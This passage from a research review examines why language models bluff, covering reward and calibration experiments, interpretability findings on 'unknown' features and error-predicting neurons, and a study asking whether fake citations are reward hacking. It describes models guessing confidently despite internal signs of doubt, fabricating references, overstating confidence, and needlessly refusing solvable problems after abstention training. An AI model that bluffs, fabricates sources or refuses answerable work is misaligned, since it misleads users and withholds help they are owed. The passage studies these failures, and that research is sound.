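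*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* found that reward models are biased towards confident wording, which is one reason preference training could encourage bluffing. Kang and colleagues found another reason in how reward models score answers they can't check. They trained reward models to judge whether an answer was correct and varied the unfamiliar examples in the training data. The reward model learned to give high scores to answers it couldn't check if all the unfamiliar examples were correct, and low scores if they were all false.

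Training can reward a chatbot for guessing if the reward model gives high scores to invented details it doesn't recognize. Kang and colleagues tested this on biographies and plot summaries of books and films. Scores that were too high did more harm than scores that were too low, and a reward model built to avoid overestimates made the chatbot's text more factual.

*TruthRL* includes experiments with preference training, which didn't stop models from abstaining. Averaged over the four question sets, Llama's abstention rate rose from 14.8% to 21.5% after preference training. Its false answers still rose from 53.1% to 57.8%, because its correct answers fell from 32.1% to 20.7%. Qwen 2.5 7B hardly changed. Llama's extra false answers therefore look more like a loss of accuracy than an increase in guessing. The effect of preference training on abstention presumably depends on what the preferences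 reward.

### Right/wrong rewards and refusals

Reinforcement learning with right/wrong rewards is a cleaner test because the reward doesn't depend on anyone's preferences about wording. Shi and colleagues used it to train four Qwen and Llama models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems. They graded answers only as right or wrong, even though every prompt told the model to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer.

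The refusal tests used questions that have no answer. Some were mathematics word problems with a necessary number removed, and others came from the SelfAware question set, such as "where are all aliens located?" On the word problems, Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct refused 30% of the time before training and 8% afterwards. The other three models refused 1% of the time or less after training. Refusals also fell on SelfAware, so a habit of answering learned from mathematics spread to very different questions.

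Before training with the reward, the models' average refusal rates across the unanswerable sets were only between 0 and 20%, so most of their tendency to answer was already there. The reward then removed much of their limited ability to refuse. The scoring may have missed some refusals, since it counted only the exact phrase "I don't know." A reply that the problem lacked information would have counted as an answer.

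Shi and colleagues replaced a tenth of the training problems with unanswerable ones and gave models a point for refusing those. Refusals on SelfAware rose from 1% to 94% in the Qwen 2.5 7B base model and from 1% to 70% in Llama. The smallest model, Qwen 2.5 Math 1.5B, reached only 35% and needed a larger share of unanswerable problems before it refused reliably.

This reward still gave no credit for saying "I don't know" to a solvable problem, so guessing remained the best policy whenever a question had an answer that the model couldn't find. The models learned to recognize questions with no answer, which is a different skill from recognizing that they don't know an answer that exists, such as a stranger's birthday. After this training, Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct refused 99% of unanswerable factual questions, but Shi and colleagues tested answerable questions only in mathematics, so the experiment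 doesn't show whether the model would also refuse many answerable factual questions. They also didn't measure factual recall.

Accuracy in mathematics usually fell by 5 points or less, though it fell by as much as 10 points on a set of 40 competition problems. When half of the training problems were unanswerable, Llama's average accuracy fell from about 36% to 25%. Some of the needless refusals may come from errors in the data. Another language model wrote the unanswerable problems, and about 13% of those the researchers checked by hand were faulty, for example because they still had an answer.

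Similar evidence comes from AbstentionBench, a 2025 benchmark by Kirichenko and colleagues. According to Damani and colleagues, it showed that language models struggle to abstain when they should and that training them to reason often makes this worse. Such comparisons can't isolate the effect of the reward if training also changes the style or length of the answers. To isolate it, researchers have to run the same training twice and change only the reward for abstaining.

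### Making abstention worthwhile

Kang and colleagues did this on a small scale with Llama 2 7B. They used two reward schemes, both of which gave 2 points for a correct answer and took away 3 for a wrong one. The first also took away 3 points for abstaining, so guessing could never score worse than abstaining. The second gave 0 points for abstaining, so answering was worthwhile only if the chance of being right exceeded 60%. On both TriviaQA and MMLU, as questions became less familiar, models trained with the first scheme guessed more and models trained with the second abstained more.

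*TruthRL* reports the same kind of comparison on newer models. It compares two rewards, keeping the model, questions and training algorithm (GRPO) the same. Both rewards gave 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. An abstention earned −1 under the binary reward and 0 under the alternative. The table shows percentages averaged over the four question sets, with no documents supplied. The abstention figures are calculated from the other two columns.

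| Model and training | Right | False | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, before training | 32.1 | 53.1 | 14.8 |
| Llama, abstention earns −1 | 36.7 | 63.3 | 0.0 |
| Llama, abstention earns 0 | 31.0 | 20.5 | 48.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, before training | 22.7 | 61.4 | 15.9 |
| Qwen, abstention earns −1 | 28.6 | 70.6 | 0.8 |
| Qwen, abstention earns 0 | 18.6 | 12.9 | 68.5 |

Changing the reward for abstaining cut Llama's false answers by about two thirds and Qwen's by more than four fifths. Only the reward differed, so it must have caused the drop. This is the strongest evidence so far that rewards can control how often a model guesses.

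The evidence would be stronger still if the researchers had measured recall separately. When abstention no longer carried a penalty, accuracy fell by 5.7 points in Llama and by 10 points in Qwen. The models may have stopped making guesses that were sometimes right, or they may have declined questions whose answers they could recall. Llama's results fit the first explanation. Under the earlier formula, both trained versions could recall about 28% of the answers and be right in 12% of their guesses, with the guessing frequency falling from 1 to 0.32. But three unknowns can nearly always be fitted to three results, so this shows only that unchanged recall is plausible. A better check would be to make both versions answer every question and compare their scores.

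Yang and colleagues found that reinforcement learning can also improve recall. The improvement may have differed between the two rewards, because a model that abstains half the time produces fewer right answers for training to reinforce. But a difference in recall can't explain the results, since the version that could abstain without penalty gave far fewer false answers despite getting slightly fewer questions right.

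The comparison with the models before this training is less favorable to the claim that guessing comes from right/wrong rewards. Llama already answered 85% of the questions at that stage. Binary reward then raised its false-answer rate by about 10 percentage points, while free abstention lowered it by about 33. Meta had already post-trained the starting model as an assistant, so its habit of answering could have come from example answers, earlier rewards or next-word training. The experiment shows that a reward can remove guessing, but it doesn't show what caused most of the guessing.

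### Different prices for an abstention

*TruthRL* also varied the reward for abstaining more finely, using Llama on CRAG questions with retrieved documents in the prompt. This comes close to the test proposed in the previous section, which varies the penalty for an error. If a right answer scores 1, a wrong one −1 and an abstention r, answering scores higher on average than abstaining only when the chance of being right exceeds (1 + r)/2. The four values of r below correspond to error penalties L of 0, 1/3, 1 and 3.

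| Value of an abstention | Answer only if the chance exceeds | Right | False | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0% | 60.3 | 39.5 | 0.2 |
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7 | 26.9 | 15.4 |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6 | 19.4 | 24.0 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5 | 15.8 | 33.7 |

False answers fall with each increase in the value of an abstention, as the reward explanation predicts. Llama also mostly withheld answers that would have been wrong. When the value of an abstention went from −1 to 0, false answers fell by about half and right answers by only 6%. Llama must therefore have had some usable signal of which answers were likely to be wrong, and many of its false answers under binary reward were guesses it could have avoided.

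The theory also predicts which answers the model should withhold at each step. From 0 to 0.5, the model should give up answers with a 50–75% chance of being right. It abstained on 9.7 more questions in every 100 and gave 6.1 fewer right answers, which is 63% of the added abstentions. From −1 to −0.5, the theory gives 0–25%, and the result was 17%. The step from −0.5 to 0 fits less well, with 13% where the theory gives 25–50%. These are net differences between separately trained models, so a small change in accuracy from one run to the next could shift them a good deal. The model also had documents to read, so the figures reflect how well it judged those documents as well as its own memory.

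Compared with a value of 0, the highest value for abstaining prevented 3.6 false answers per 100 questions but also lost 6.1 right ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a false answer does. The loss isn't a failure of the training, since the reward favored abstaining even when the model's answer was probably right.

The models were trained only on CRAG, but the results held up on questions unlike those in the training set. On Natural Questions, training with a reward of 0 for abstention reduced Llama's false answers from 49.2% to 30.9% and left its accuracy almost unchanged (43.9% before, 43.8% after). On GSM8K, the model trained this way declined only 2.7% of the problems and solved 84.6%, slightly more than before training. The R-Tuning version declined 91.3% and solved 2.4%. Both methods taught Llama to say "I don't know" about facts, but R-Tuning also taught it to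 refuse mathematics it could do. R-Tuning labels a fixed list of questions as unknown, whereas reinforcement learning keeps comparing abstentions with whatever answers the model can currently produce.

Some of the improvement came from more right answers rather than more abstentions. On CRAG questions that compare two named things, false answers fell from 39.8% to 16.5%, while right answers rose by 19 points and abstentions by only about 4 points. The training seems to have made the model better at finding the answers to these questions, so the drop in false answers is weak evidence about guessing.

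### Rewards for honest confidence

A model can also avoid bluffing by giving its best guess and saying how unsure it is. Damani and colleagues trained models to do this by adding a penalty based on the Brier score, a measure that weather forecasters use. The model gives an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1. If c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

c − (q − c)²

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong |
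|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | −1 |
| 50% | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| 10% | 0.19 | −0.01 |
| 0% | 0 | 0 |

If the answer has a chance p of being right, the model gets the highest average reward, p², by stating exactly p as its confidence. It should therefore pick the answer most likely to be right and report the chance honestly. A logarithmic penalty for misstated confidence would not have this property. An honest answer with a 50% chance of being right would get an average reward of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, while an answer certain to be wrong, given with a stated confidence of zero, would get 0.

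This reward discourages the model from overstating its confidence, but it doesn't encourage abstention, because the expected reward, p², is never negative. Even a guess at a stranger's birthday earns slightly more than zero on average, provided the model marks it as almost certainly wrong.

Damani and colleagues trained the base Qwen 2.5 7B model on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining information from several paragraphs. They removed some of the necessary paragraphs so that the evidence was often incomplete. The model got 63.0% of new questions right when trained with an ordinary right/wrong reward and 62.1% with the added penalty. The average gap between stated confidence and accuracy was 37 points with the ordinary reward and 3 points with the penalty.

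The model trained on the right/wrong reward seems to have claimed near-total certainty about everything. The published results match what we would expect from a model that says "100%" every time and is right 63% of the time: a 37-point gap between confidence and accuracy, and stated confidence that doesn't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The model had not been trained to state a confidence, though, so part of its failure may be lack of practice. When Damani and colleagues told it to analyze its uncertainty before stating a confidence, the gap shrank only from 37 to 34 points. The model trained with the penalty had a gap of 9 points even without writing such an analysis, so the reward mattered much more than the prompt.

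The improvement carried over to six other question sets, including trivia, science and mathematics. On these sets, the gap was 40 points in the base model, 46 after training with the right/wrong reward and 21 after training with the penalty. Accuracy was 53.9% with the right/wrong reward and 56.2% with the penalty. Neither reward gave credit for abstaining, so these accuracy figures are easier to compare than those in *TruthRL*, and there is no sign in them that the penalty reduced the model's knowledge. Changing the reward altered how confidently the model stated its false answers while accuracy stayed about level, which supports the part of the reward explanation that concerns bluffing.

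Training on 15,000 mathematics problems gave similar results, with accuracy of 72.9% and 72.7% and gaps of 26 and 10 points. One variant was first fine-tuned on examples of how to discuss uncertainty, written for 500 problems. It had the best calibration, but its accuracy on other subjects was 43.8%, below the base model's 47.8%. Damani and colleagues suspect that the fine-tuning erased some of what the model had learned.

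Even for the model trained with the penalty on HotpotQA, stated confidence only moderately distinguished right answers from wrong ones. In pairs of one right and one wrong answer, the right one had the higher confidence about 69% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A developer who used that confidence to decide when the model should abstain would still let through many false answers and withhold many correct ones.

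## What happens inside the network when it answers without knowing

A false answer is a bluff, and a reward for abstaining can target it, only if the model has a usable signal that it doesn't know the answer. Researchers have looked for such signals in the network's internal activity, and some have altered that activity to see whether the model then answers or declines.

### A default towards declining

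*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, Transformer Circuits Thread, 2025) traces one such sign in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. The paper breaks down the model's activity into features, which are patterns that tend to appear along with a recognizable concept, such as basketball or an unfamiliar name. It then maps which features strengthen or weaken others for a given prompt.

One of their prompts used a name the model didn't recognize, Michael Batkin. When the researchers gave Haiku the plain text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", so that it worked like a base model, it continued with "Pickleball" and a description of the game. In the chat format, the same question produced an apology and a statement that the model could find no definitive record of a sports figure with that name.

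In the chat version, features related to sports push the model towards naming a sport, but a group of "can't answer" features pushes it more strongly towards an apology. The "can't answer" features get input from features that are active in any chat, so the model declines by default. Features for unfamiliar names, which are active for any name unless something suppresses them, add to the push towards an apology.

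When asked about Michael Jordan, Haiku answers "Basketball". Features related to Jordan activate features for known people and known answers, which suppress the "can't answer" features. The researchers tested this account by changing the features. When they strengthened the known-answer features in the Batkin prompt, Haiku stopped declining and named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. When they weakened those features in the Jordan prompt, it sometimes replied with words like "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified".

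This mechanism can fail when a name is familiar but the fact isn't available. When the researchers asked Haiku to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, it gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he didn't write. It declined to name one by Josh Batson, a less well-known author. Karpathy's name had weakly activated several of the features that Jordan's name activates. When the researchers suppressed those features strongly enough, the "can't answer" features became more active and Haiku declined to name a paper by Karpathy, so the false answer depended on the familiarity of his name.

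The Anthropic researchers also report results that fit this explanation less well. Strengthening the unfamiliar-name features wasn't enough to make Haiku decline the Jordan question. In most of the interventions, the researchers had to push features far beyond their normal levels, which suggests that the circuit is only part of the mechanism. The published examples are also ones where the method worked. The researchers don't report whether Haiku could name one of Karpathy's real papers when asked differently, so we can't tell whether it had never stored a title or had failed to recall one.

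Features for "I don't know" can respond to a role the model is playing as well as to gaps in its memory. In a short study on the Transformer Circuits Thread, researchers told a model to act as a preschool student and asked it for the square root of 27. The model called this a problem for grown-ups and suggested playing with blocks, although it gave the correct answer, 3√3, without those instructions. The role had strengthened the "I don't know" features.

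### Familiarity and recall

In *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues had already found signs of familiarity in openly available models. They asked Gemma 2 about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an item as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and unknown if it got every fact wrong. They discarded the rest.

They then searched for directions in the network that separated the two groups. The network's internal state at each word is a long list of numbers, and a direction is a fixed pattern in that list that can be present more or less strongly. One direction was active almost only on unknown items, and this held for all four kinds of item. It responded to altered names such as "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men". Another direction responded to known items.

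To test what these directions do, Ferrando and colleagues put 100 questions about unknown items to the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. When they added the "unknown" direction to the model's internal state, it declined to answer almost every time. When they changed its weights so that no part of the network could write to that direction, it declined much less often. The model had also declined to answer a question about Wilson Brown, a basketball player who doesn't exist, but it invented an answer when they added the "known" direction. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. The added directions were about twice as large as the internal state they were added to.

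The researchers found both directions using a tool trained on the base model, so pretraining had already produced a sign of unfamiliarity. Post-training seems to have connected that sign to declining to answer, which would explain why plain-text Haiku names a sport for Michael Batkin while the chat version apologizes.

The "unknown" direction also affects recall. In Gemma, as in the small models that Zucchet and colleagues studied, late attention layers fetch a fact from the last word of the name. Some of the components that do this attend more to known names than to unknown ones. Adding the "unknown" direction to a known name reduced this attention, and adding the "known" direction increased it. A model that wrongly treats a name as unfamiliar may therefore fail to look up a fact it has stored.

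### An error that fits both explanations

Suppose a model answers whenever it recognizes the name in a question and declines otherwise. It gets 100 questions, and all its guesses are wrong.

| | Fact available | Fact not available |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar name | 60 right answers | 20 false answers |
| Unfamiliar name | 5 needless refusals | 15 correct refusals |

The model lacks the answer to 35 questions and guesses on 20 of them, a guessing frequency of 57%. It guesses this often because it treats recognizing a person as knowing the fact. The 20 false answers occur both because the facts aren't available (the memory explanation) and because the model answers anyway (the reward explanation). The model misjudges its own memory in the same step that determines whether it answers.

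If familiarity with a name is the model's only sign of whether its answer is right, a reward for abstaining can't remove the 20 false answers without also removing the 60 right ones. If each error loses L points, answering about every familiar name earns 60 − 20L points. Training would favour answering until L reached 3, and declining everything above that. To do better, the model needs a sign specific to the fact being asked about.

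Ferrando and colleagues looked for a finer sign of this kind in the chat version of an earlier model, Gemma 2B. They set aside the questions the model declined and examined its activity just before it began each answer. Activity along one direction differed between right and wrong answers. Given a random right answer and a random wrong one, this activity could be used to identify the wrong one about 73% of the time (an AUROC of about 0.73), compared with 50% by chance. In ordinary text, the same direction responds to phrases about missing information, such as a statement that the cause of a fire "remains under investigation".

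Before many of its false answers, a direction in the model's activations associated with missing information was active, and the model answered anyway. This is close to bluffing. But the direction might respond to obscure films and songs in general, in which case it would track how obscure the item is rather than whether the model knows the particular fact.

### Neurons that predict false answers

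In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for individual neurons (single units in a feed-forward layer) whose activity predicts false answers. They sampled ten answers to each of many trivia questions and kept 1,000 questions that the model always answered correctly and 1,000 that it always answered incorrectly, never declining to answer. They trained a classifier to detect false answers from the neurons' activity, with a penalty that made it rely on as few neurons as possible.

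The classifier used between 1 and 35 of every 100,000 neurons in the six models tested. It sorted new trivia answers correctly 70–84% of the time, compared with 56–68% for a classifier using the same number of random neurons. It also worked on biomedical questions (66–76%). It usually did very well on questions about things that don't exist, but in Llama 3.1 8B it scored 43%, below the 51% for random neurons. The classifier may partly have learned to spot obscure subjects, because the right and wrong answers in its training data came from different questions.

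When Gao and colleagues amplified the neurons, the models more often accepted false premises (such as that cats have feathers), followed misleading text, gave up right answers when a user objected, and complied with harmful requests. Suppressing the neurons generally had the opposite effect, though not every model changed steadily. The researchers conclude that the neurons promote compliance in general, and that guessing is one form of it.

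The neurons already predicted false answers before post-training, the stage when rewards might be expected to teach a model to satisfy the user. Classifiers built on the chat models also detected false answers in the corresponding base models, with AUROC scores above 86% on trivia in the two Mistral models. In most of the models, instruction tuning changed these neurons' weights less than those of other neurons. This is good evidence that the neurons' link to false answers arises in pretraining. It is weaker evidence that the tendency to satisfy the user does, because a base model only continues text and has no user to satisfy. Post-training could have given the existing neurons a new effect without changing them much, by changing the parts of the network that receive their output.

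In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) repeated the search in Gemma 3 4B and a medical version of it. The classifiers again predicted false answers. But 19 of the 22 neurons selected in Gemma were strongly correlated with neurons the method had not selected, and refitting the classifier on resampled data often selected different ones. The activity that predicts false answers seems to be spread over many neurons, and the method seems to pick a few of them more or less arbitrarily.

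The interventions by Cavus and colleagues had small effects. Suppressing the neurons in Gemma lowered its accuracy on trivia from 49.6% to 47.2%, while amplifying them gave 49.0%. The researchers treat the drop as confirmation that the neurons matter because it was statistically significant. But they report 48.2% for random neurons from the same layers, so more than half of the drop may not be specific to these neurons. Their grader also counted refusals as wrong. If suppression made the model refuse more often, some of the lost accuracy could be correct guesses it no longer made, but the results don't separate refusals from errors.

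### What probes recover

A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict something from a network's internal activity. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) trained probes to predict whether an answer was right, using the base and chat versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. They left out refusals. The probes predicted this well from activity at the end of the question, less well as the model began its reply, and best at the words that gave the answer, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut.

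The table compares four signals on trivia questions in the chat versions. The "caught" columns are estimates of how many false answers a model could withhold if it also withheld 10% of its right answers. The estimates assume each signal's scores for right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width.

| Signal | Mistral, AUROC | Mistral, caught | Llama, AUROC | Llama, caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
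| Lowest output score within the answer | 75% | 37% | 79% | 44% |
| Model's own rating of its answer | 74% | 36% | 73% | 34% |
| Probe at the end of the question | 76% | 39% | 77% | 41% |
| Probe at the answer | 85% | 57% | 83% | 53% |

For the second signal, Orgad and colleagues asked the model whether its answer was true and used the probability it gave to "true". This worked almost as well as a probe at the end of the question. A model can therefore express some of its uncertainty when asked, without extra training, even if it worded its answer confidently.

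The probe at the answer is the most accurate, but the model has already produced the answer by then. A model that writes out its reasoning first could still use this information, but one that replies immediately would have to retract its answer. The probe was also trained on a large set of answers that researchers had marked right or wrong. It shows that the information is in the network, but the model may not be able to act on it without similar training.

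A probe can also show that a network has information about the right answer while the model gives a wrong one. Orgad and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each question and had the probe choose the one most likely to be right. This raised accuracy by 30 to 40 points on some types of question, such as those where Mistral usually gave the same wrong answer but produced the right one at least once. It made little difference on questions the model already mostly got right.

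*Inside-Out* (Gekhman et al., 2025) defines "hidden knowledge" as factual knowledge that a model encodes but doesn't express in its outputs. It found varying amounts in every model studied. In the most extreme case, a model had perfect knowledge of an answer by the paper's internal measure but was very unlikely to produce it even once in repeated sampling. WikiProfile found the same kind of gap by questioning models in different ways.

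Hidden knowledge supports the memory explanation more than the reward explanation, because it shows that a network can contain the right answer and still fail to produce it. It doesn't by itself show bluffing, because a network can contain information that favours the right answer without containing any sign, when it answers, that the answer it gives is wrong.

### Whether a probe works on other tasks

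If models had one general sign of error, a probe trained to detect errors on one task should detect them on others. Orgad and colleagues tested this with ten sets of questions, including trivia, mathematics and film reviews. Most probes appeared to transfer, but the model's output scores alone could account for most of their success. Beyond what those scores explained, probes transferred mainly between tasks that use similar skills, such as different sets of factual questions.

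In *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, Vaddi and Vaddi (2026) ran a similar test on neurons. They trained classifiers on six kinds of question in five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The average AUROC was 78% on the kind of question a classifier was trained on, but only 56% on other kinds. They conclude that hallucination has no universal sign in the network.

That is probably right if "hallucination" means any wrong answer. But their tasks included judging the tone of financial news, making moral judgements and finding security flaws in code. Mistakes on these tasks usually aren't failures to recall a fact, so a classifier trained on trivia would be expected to miss them. Classifiers transfer better between different kinds of factual questions. Those built by Gao and colleagues worked on biomedical questions after training only on trivia. Cavus and colleagues used trivia, web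 searches and biomedical questions, and their classifiers did better than chance whichever set they trained on and whichever other set they tested on, although no neuron appeared in all three sets.

These results support the idea that, at least in small models, the same sign can reveal missing knowledge about many kinds of facts. Developers couldn't assume that it would also reveal errors in reasoning.

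### False answers without a sign of doubt

Some false answers may come with no sign of doubt. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi et al., 2025) examines false answers that models give with high certainty. These look like sincere errors.

Orgad and colleagues sorted questions by how much the model's 30 sampled answers varied. In one group, the model gave the same wrong answer at least half the time. In another, it gave more than ten different answers. Probes identified the second group well, with AUROC scores of 84–90%, but scored only 59–67% on the first. DeepSeek-V3's three different birthdays would be an example of the kind that is easier to detect, and the repeated substitutions suggested by Yang and colleagues' results would be examples of the harder kind.

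A model can seem certain of a wrong answer, repeating it again and again, while its network contains information against that answer. In the experiment where a probe chose among the 30 answers, it often picked the right one even when the model had mostly repeated a wrong one. The previous result doesn't rule this out, because those probes had to tell each group apart from all the others, which is a different task from telling whether an answer is wrong.

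Kim and colleagues tested seven uncertainty-based methods for detecting errors. After the invitation to say "I don't know", 4% of errors persisted without any expression of doubt, and the methods missed half of these on average. Before the invitation, they had missed about a third of the persistent errors. If the average method is a fair guide, about 2 in every 100 wrong answers came with neither an admission of doubt nor a sign that the method could detect.

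That figure is rough, because the methods differed widely and a better one might find signs that these missed. Methods that read the network's internal activity did better on persistent errors than methods that looked for doubt in the text, so sincere errors may be rarer than the model's replies suggest. But the questions were short and factual, and the result might not hold for widespread misconceptions, where the training text supports the wrong answer.

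### Bullshit, confabulation, lying and bluffing

Writers disagree about what to call these false answers, partly because the terms imply different causes. Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024) argue in *ChatGPT is Bullshit* for the term "bullshit", which the philosopher Harry Frankfurt defined as speech by someone who doesn't care whether it's true. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) also uses the word for indifference to truth.

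It's hard to say what caring about truth would mean for a network, but one can test for indifference in a narrower sense, by checking whether signs of truth or ignorance inside the network make no difference to its answers. Base models come close to this. Haiku's "Pickleball" was a likely continuation of the sentence, and the unfamiliar name did not suppress that answer.

The description fits chat models less well. Haiku declined to answer a question about Michael Batkin in the chat format, and Gemma declined less often after Ferrando and colleagues removed the "unknown" direction. Signs of ignorance therefore affect what these models write. In *TruthRL*, a reward for abstaining also led Llama to withhold answers, most of which were wrong.

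*Abstention geometry: knowledge and behaviour are dissociable*, a forum post on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, reports that the model represents whether a question has an answer separately from its tendency to abstain. If the finding holds up, it would mean that the model sometimes has the information it needs to abstain and answers anyway. The post compares this to "vincible ignorance", a religious term for doing wrong while well aware of what is right, but the comparison goes further than the evidence, because a representation that the model doesn't use isn't the same as awareness.

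"Confabulation" is a clinical term for the false accounts that patients with some kinds of brain damage give to fill gaps in their memory, with no intention to deceive. Using the word in this sense for a model requires showing that the fact was unavailable and that the model had no sign of the gap. Haiku's answer about Karpathy is a good candidate, because a familiar name had suppressed the features that would normally have made it decline. But the known-answer features were only weakly active, so a usable sign of doubt may have remained.

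Kim and colleagues use "confabulation" for a broader group of errors. Most of these were replaced by some expression of doubt when the prompt invited one, so many were probably not confabulations in the clinical sense. Researchers haven't agreed on the term. In an earlier study that Kim and colleagues cite, about 40% of researchers preferred "fabrication".

Lying requires more than answering without knowing, because a liar believes that a statement is false and says it so that someone else will believe it. To show that a model is lying, researchers would need to find that the network represents the particular answer as false, and that the model gives the answer because it will mislead the reader. Probes provide at most some evidence for the first, and they may only detect that a subject is obscure. None of the experiments here tests the second. Reward models that favour confident wording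 could teach a chatbot to sound convincing, but it could learn this without representing its answers as false.

Among these examples, the closest to a lie is the model that avoided a question it could answer while playing a preschool student, but it was following instructions to play that role. When Gao and colleagues amplified the neurons they studied, models more often gave up a right answer after a user objected. This is also not clearly a lie, because the objection may have led the model to assign a higher probability to a different answer.

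There is better evidence for bluffing. A model bluffs when it guesses confidently despite a usable sign that it doesn't know the answer, whether or not it intends to mislead. Ferrando and colleagues found a sign of missing information before many false answers, and Orgad and colleagues found that models could report some of their doubt when asked. Kim and colleagues saw a similar effect when they invited models to say "I don't know." These results suggest that bluffing is common in small chat models answering factual questions.

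These results don't show how common bluffing is. A signal that ranks three out of four pairs correctly could mean weak doubt about nearly all false answers, or strong doubt about some and none about the rest. In the first case, almost every false answer would be a mild bluff. In the second, a model could learn to withhold some of its false answers while losing few correct ones, but the rest would be sincere errors that rewarding abstention could not prevent.

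## Tests that change the incentive while the model's knowledge stays fixed

Retraining a model under a new reward can also change what it recalls, which made the accuracy figures in *TruthRL* hard to interpret. Changing the prompt doesn't alter the model's parameters, so the stored facts stay the same. If adding one sentence to the prompt removes many of a model's false answers, that sentence must have changed how the model recalls facts or how it decides whether to answer.

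The table compares the reward explanation with the strictest version of the memory explanation, in which the model has no sign that its answer is wrong.

| Test | Reward explanation | Memory explanation, no sign of doubt |
|---|---|---|
| State a larger penalty for errors | The model withholds more answers, mostly wrong ones | The model gives the same answers |
| Invite the model to abstain | Many false answers become "I don't know" | False answers remain |
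| Ask the same question again | Wrong answers often vary | The same wrong answer returns |
| Compare two models with equal accuracy | Numbers of false answers can differ widely | Numbers of false answers are similar |

If a model gives different answers when asked the same question repeatedly, that is evidence against its having stored the fact incorrectly, but a model that never stored the fact would also guess differently each time. These tests can't show where a habit of guessing came from, because training on next-word prediction and example answers can produce that habit without any reward.

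### Asking for citations

Invented references are a useful test case because the singleton bound explains them poorly and readers often accept a reference without looking it up. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) tested whether models invent more references when a prompt asks for sources. He registered his hypotheses and analysis plan before querying any model.

He wrote 900 questions, divided equally among US federal court cases, academic papers and medical research. A third concern well-known works, and another third concern real but obscure works with 2 to 49 citations. The rest concern something that doesn't exist, so any citation a model offers is false.

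Naboulsi put the questions to twelve openly available checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved at different points in training. The three model families were Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.1 70B, both post-trained with a recipe called Tülu 3, and OLMo 2 13B. Each family included a base model, a version fine-tuned on examples, a version with preference training added, and the final release.

Each checkpoint answered every question under four prompts. One was the question alone. Another asked for at least two academic citations. A third told the model to admit uncertainty and not guess at a source. The last asked for at least three substantial paragraphs and didn't mention sources.

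Naboulsi checked the citations in the 43,200 responses against databases, then had a language model with web search review the doubtful ones. He counted a response as fabricated if at least one of its citations was fake. A response without citations counted as clean.

| Prompt | Base models, fabricated | Post-trained models, fabricated |
|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 9.0% | 34.2% |
| Question and a request for citations | 0.8% | 73.7% |

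These estimates adjust for differences between questions and between checkpoints. The raw rates show the same pattern, falling from 15.8% to 2.5% in base models and rising from 39.5% to 68.9% in post-trained ones. The request increased the share of post-trained responses with a fake citation without changing any model's knowledge.

Longer answers have more room for citations, but length accounts for only part of the increase. When asked for a long answer with no mention of sources, post-trained models fabricated citations in about 45% of responses, 28 percentage points less than when asked for citations.

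The fall in base models is less certain than the rise in post-trained models, which hardly changed when Naboulsi later added three checkpoints. One of these was the base version of Qwen 2.5 72B. Its raw fabrication rate rose from 47.8% to 71.7% when the prompt asked for citations, much as a post-trained model's would, and he doesn't know why.

The fabrication rates are also uncertain. In a second review, a model checked 6,852 citations that the databases had accepted as real and judged 27% of them fake. Without this correction, the rate in post-trained models rises only to 57.2% when the prompt asks for citations. Naboulsi labeled a sample by hand and agreed with 80% of the model's "fabricated" verdicts, but nobody else checked his labels. The model also began calling more citations fabricated partway through the study. Most of his tests found no sign that this shift affected some prompts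 more than others, so the differences between prompts are more reliable than the rates themselves.

### Base models rarely cite anything

OLMo's base model included a citation in only 5.3% of its responses, compared with 76.3% for the final release, so the low fabrication rates in base models don't show that they are careful about sources. The next table combines results from all four prompts. Its last column, calculated from the published figures, gives the share of fabricated responses among those that cited something Naboulsi could check.

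| Model | Responses with a citation | Responses with a fake citation | Fabricated share of citing responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 13B, base | 5.3% | 3.3% | 64% |
| OLMo 2 13B, final | 76.3% | 48.9% | 64% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 21.3% | 9.4% | 44% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, final Tülu 3 | 80.3% | 52.8% | 66% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, base | 18.7% | 9.0% | 49% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, final Tülu 3 | 84.2% | 40.7% | 48% |

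In OLMo and the larger Llama, post-training made citations far more common but barely changed the share of citing responses that contained fabricated ones. That share rose in the smaller Llama, partly because its final version gave more citations per response. The comparison is rough, since the base and final models may have cited on different questions. Still, most of the increase in fake citations seems to come from models offering citations more often, which corresponds to a higher guessing frequency g in the earlier formula.

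Post-training could have caused this without rewarding fake sources. It teaches models to follow instructions, and a model that complies with a request for sources but can't recall any has to invent them. Naboulsi calls this the obvious rival explanation and says his experiment can't rule it out. He concludes that reward hacking is possible but unproven.

The timing of the increase also fits learning from examples. Across the three model families, fine-tuning on examples raised the overall fabrication rate by 20 to 31 percentage points, and preference training added another 12 to 16. The final stage changed the rate by less than 2 points. In the two Llama families, that stage was reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the kind of training closest to binary grading. The largest increase came before the models were rewarded for their answers, as we would expect from Schulman's argument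 about copied behavior. Preference training may have rewarded citations, but Naboulsi didn't vary what it rewarded.

### Obscure and unanswerable questions

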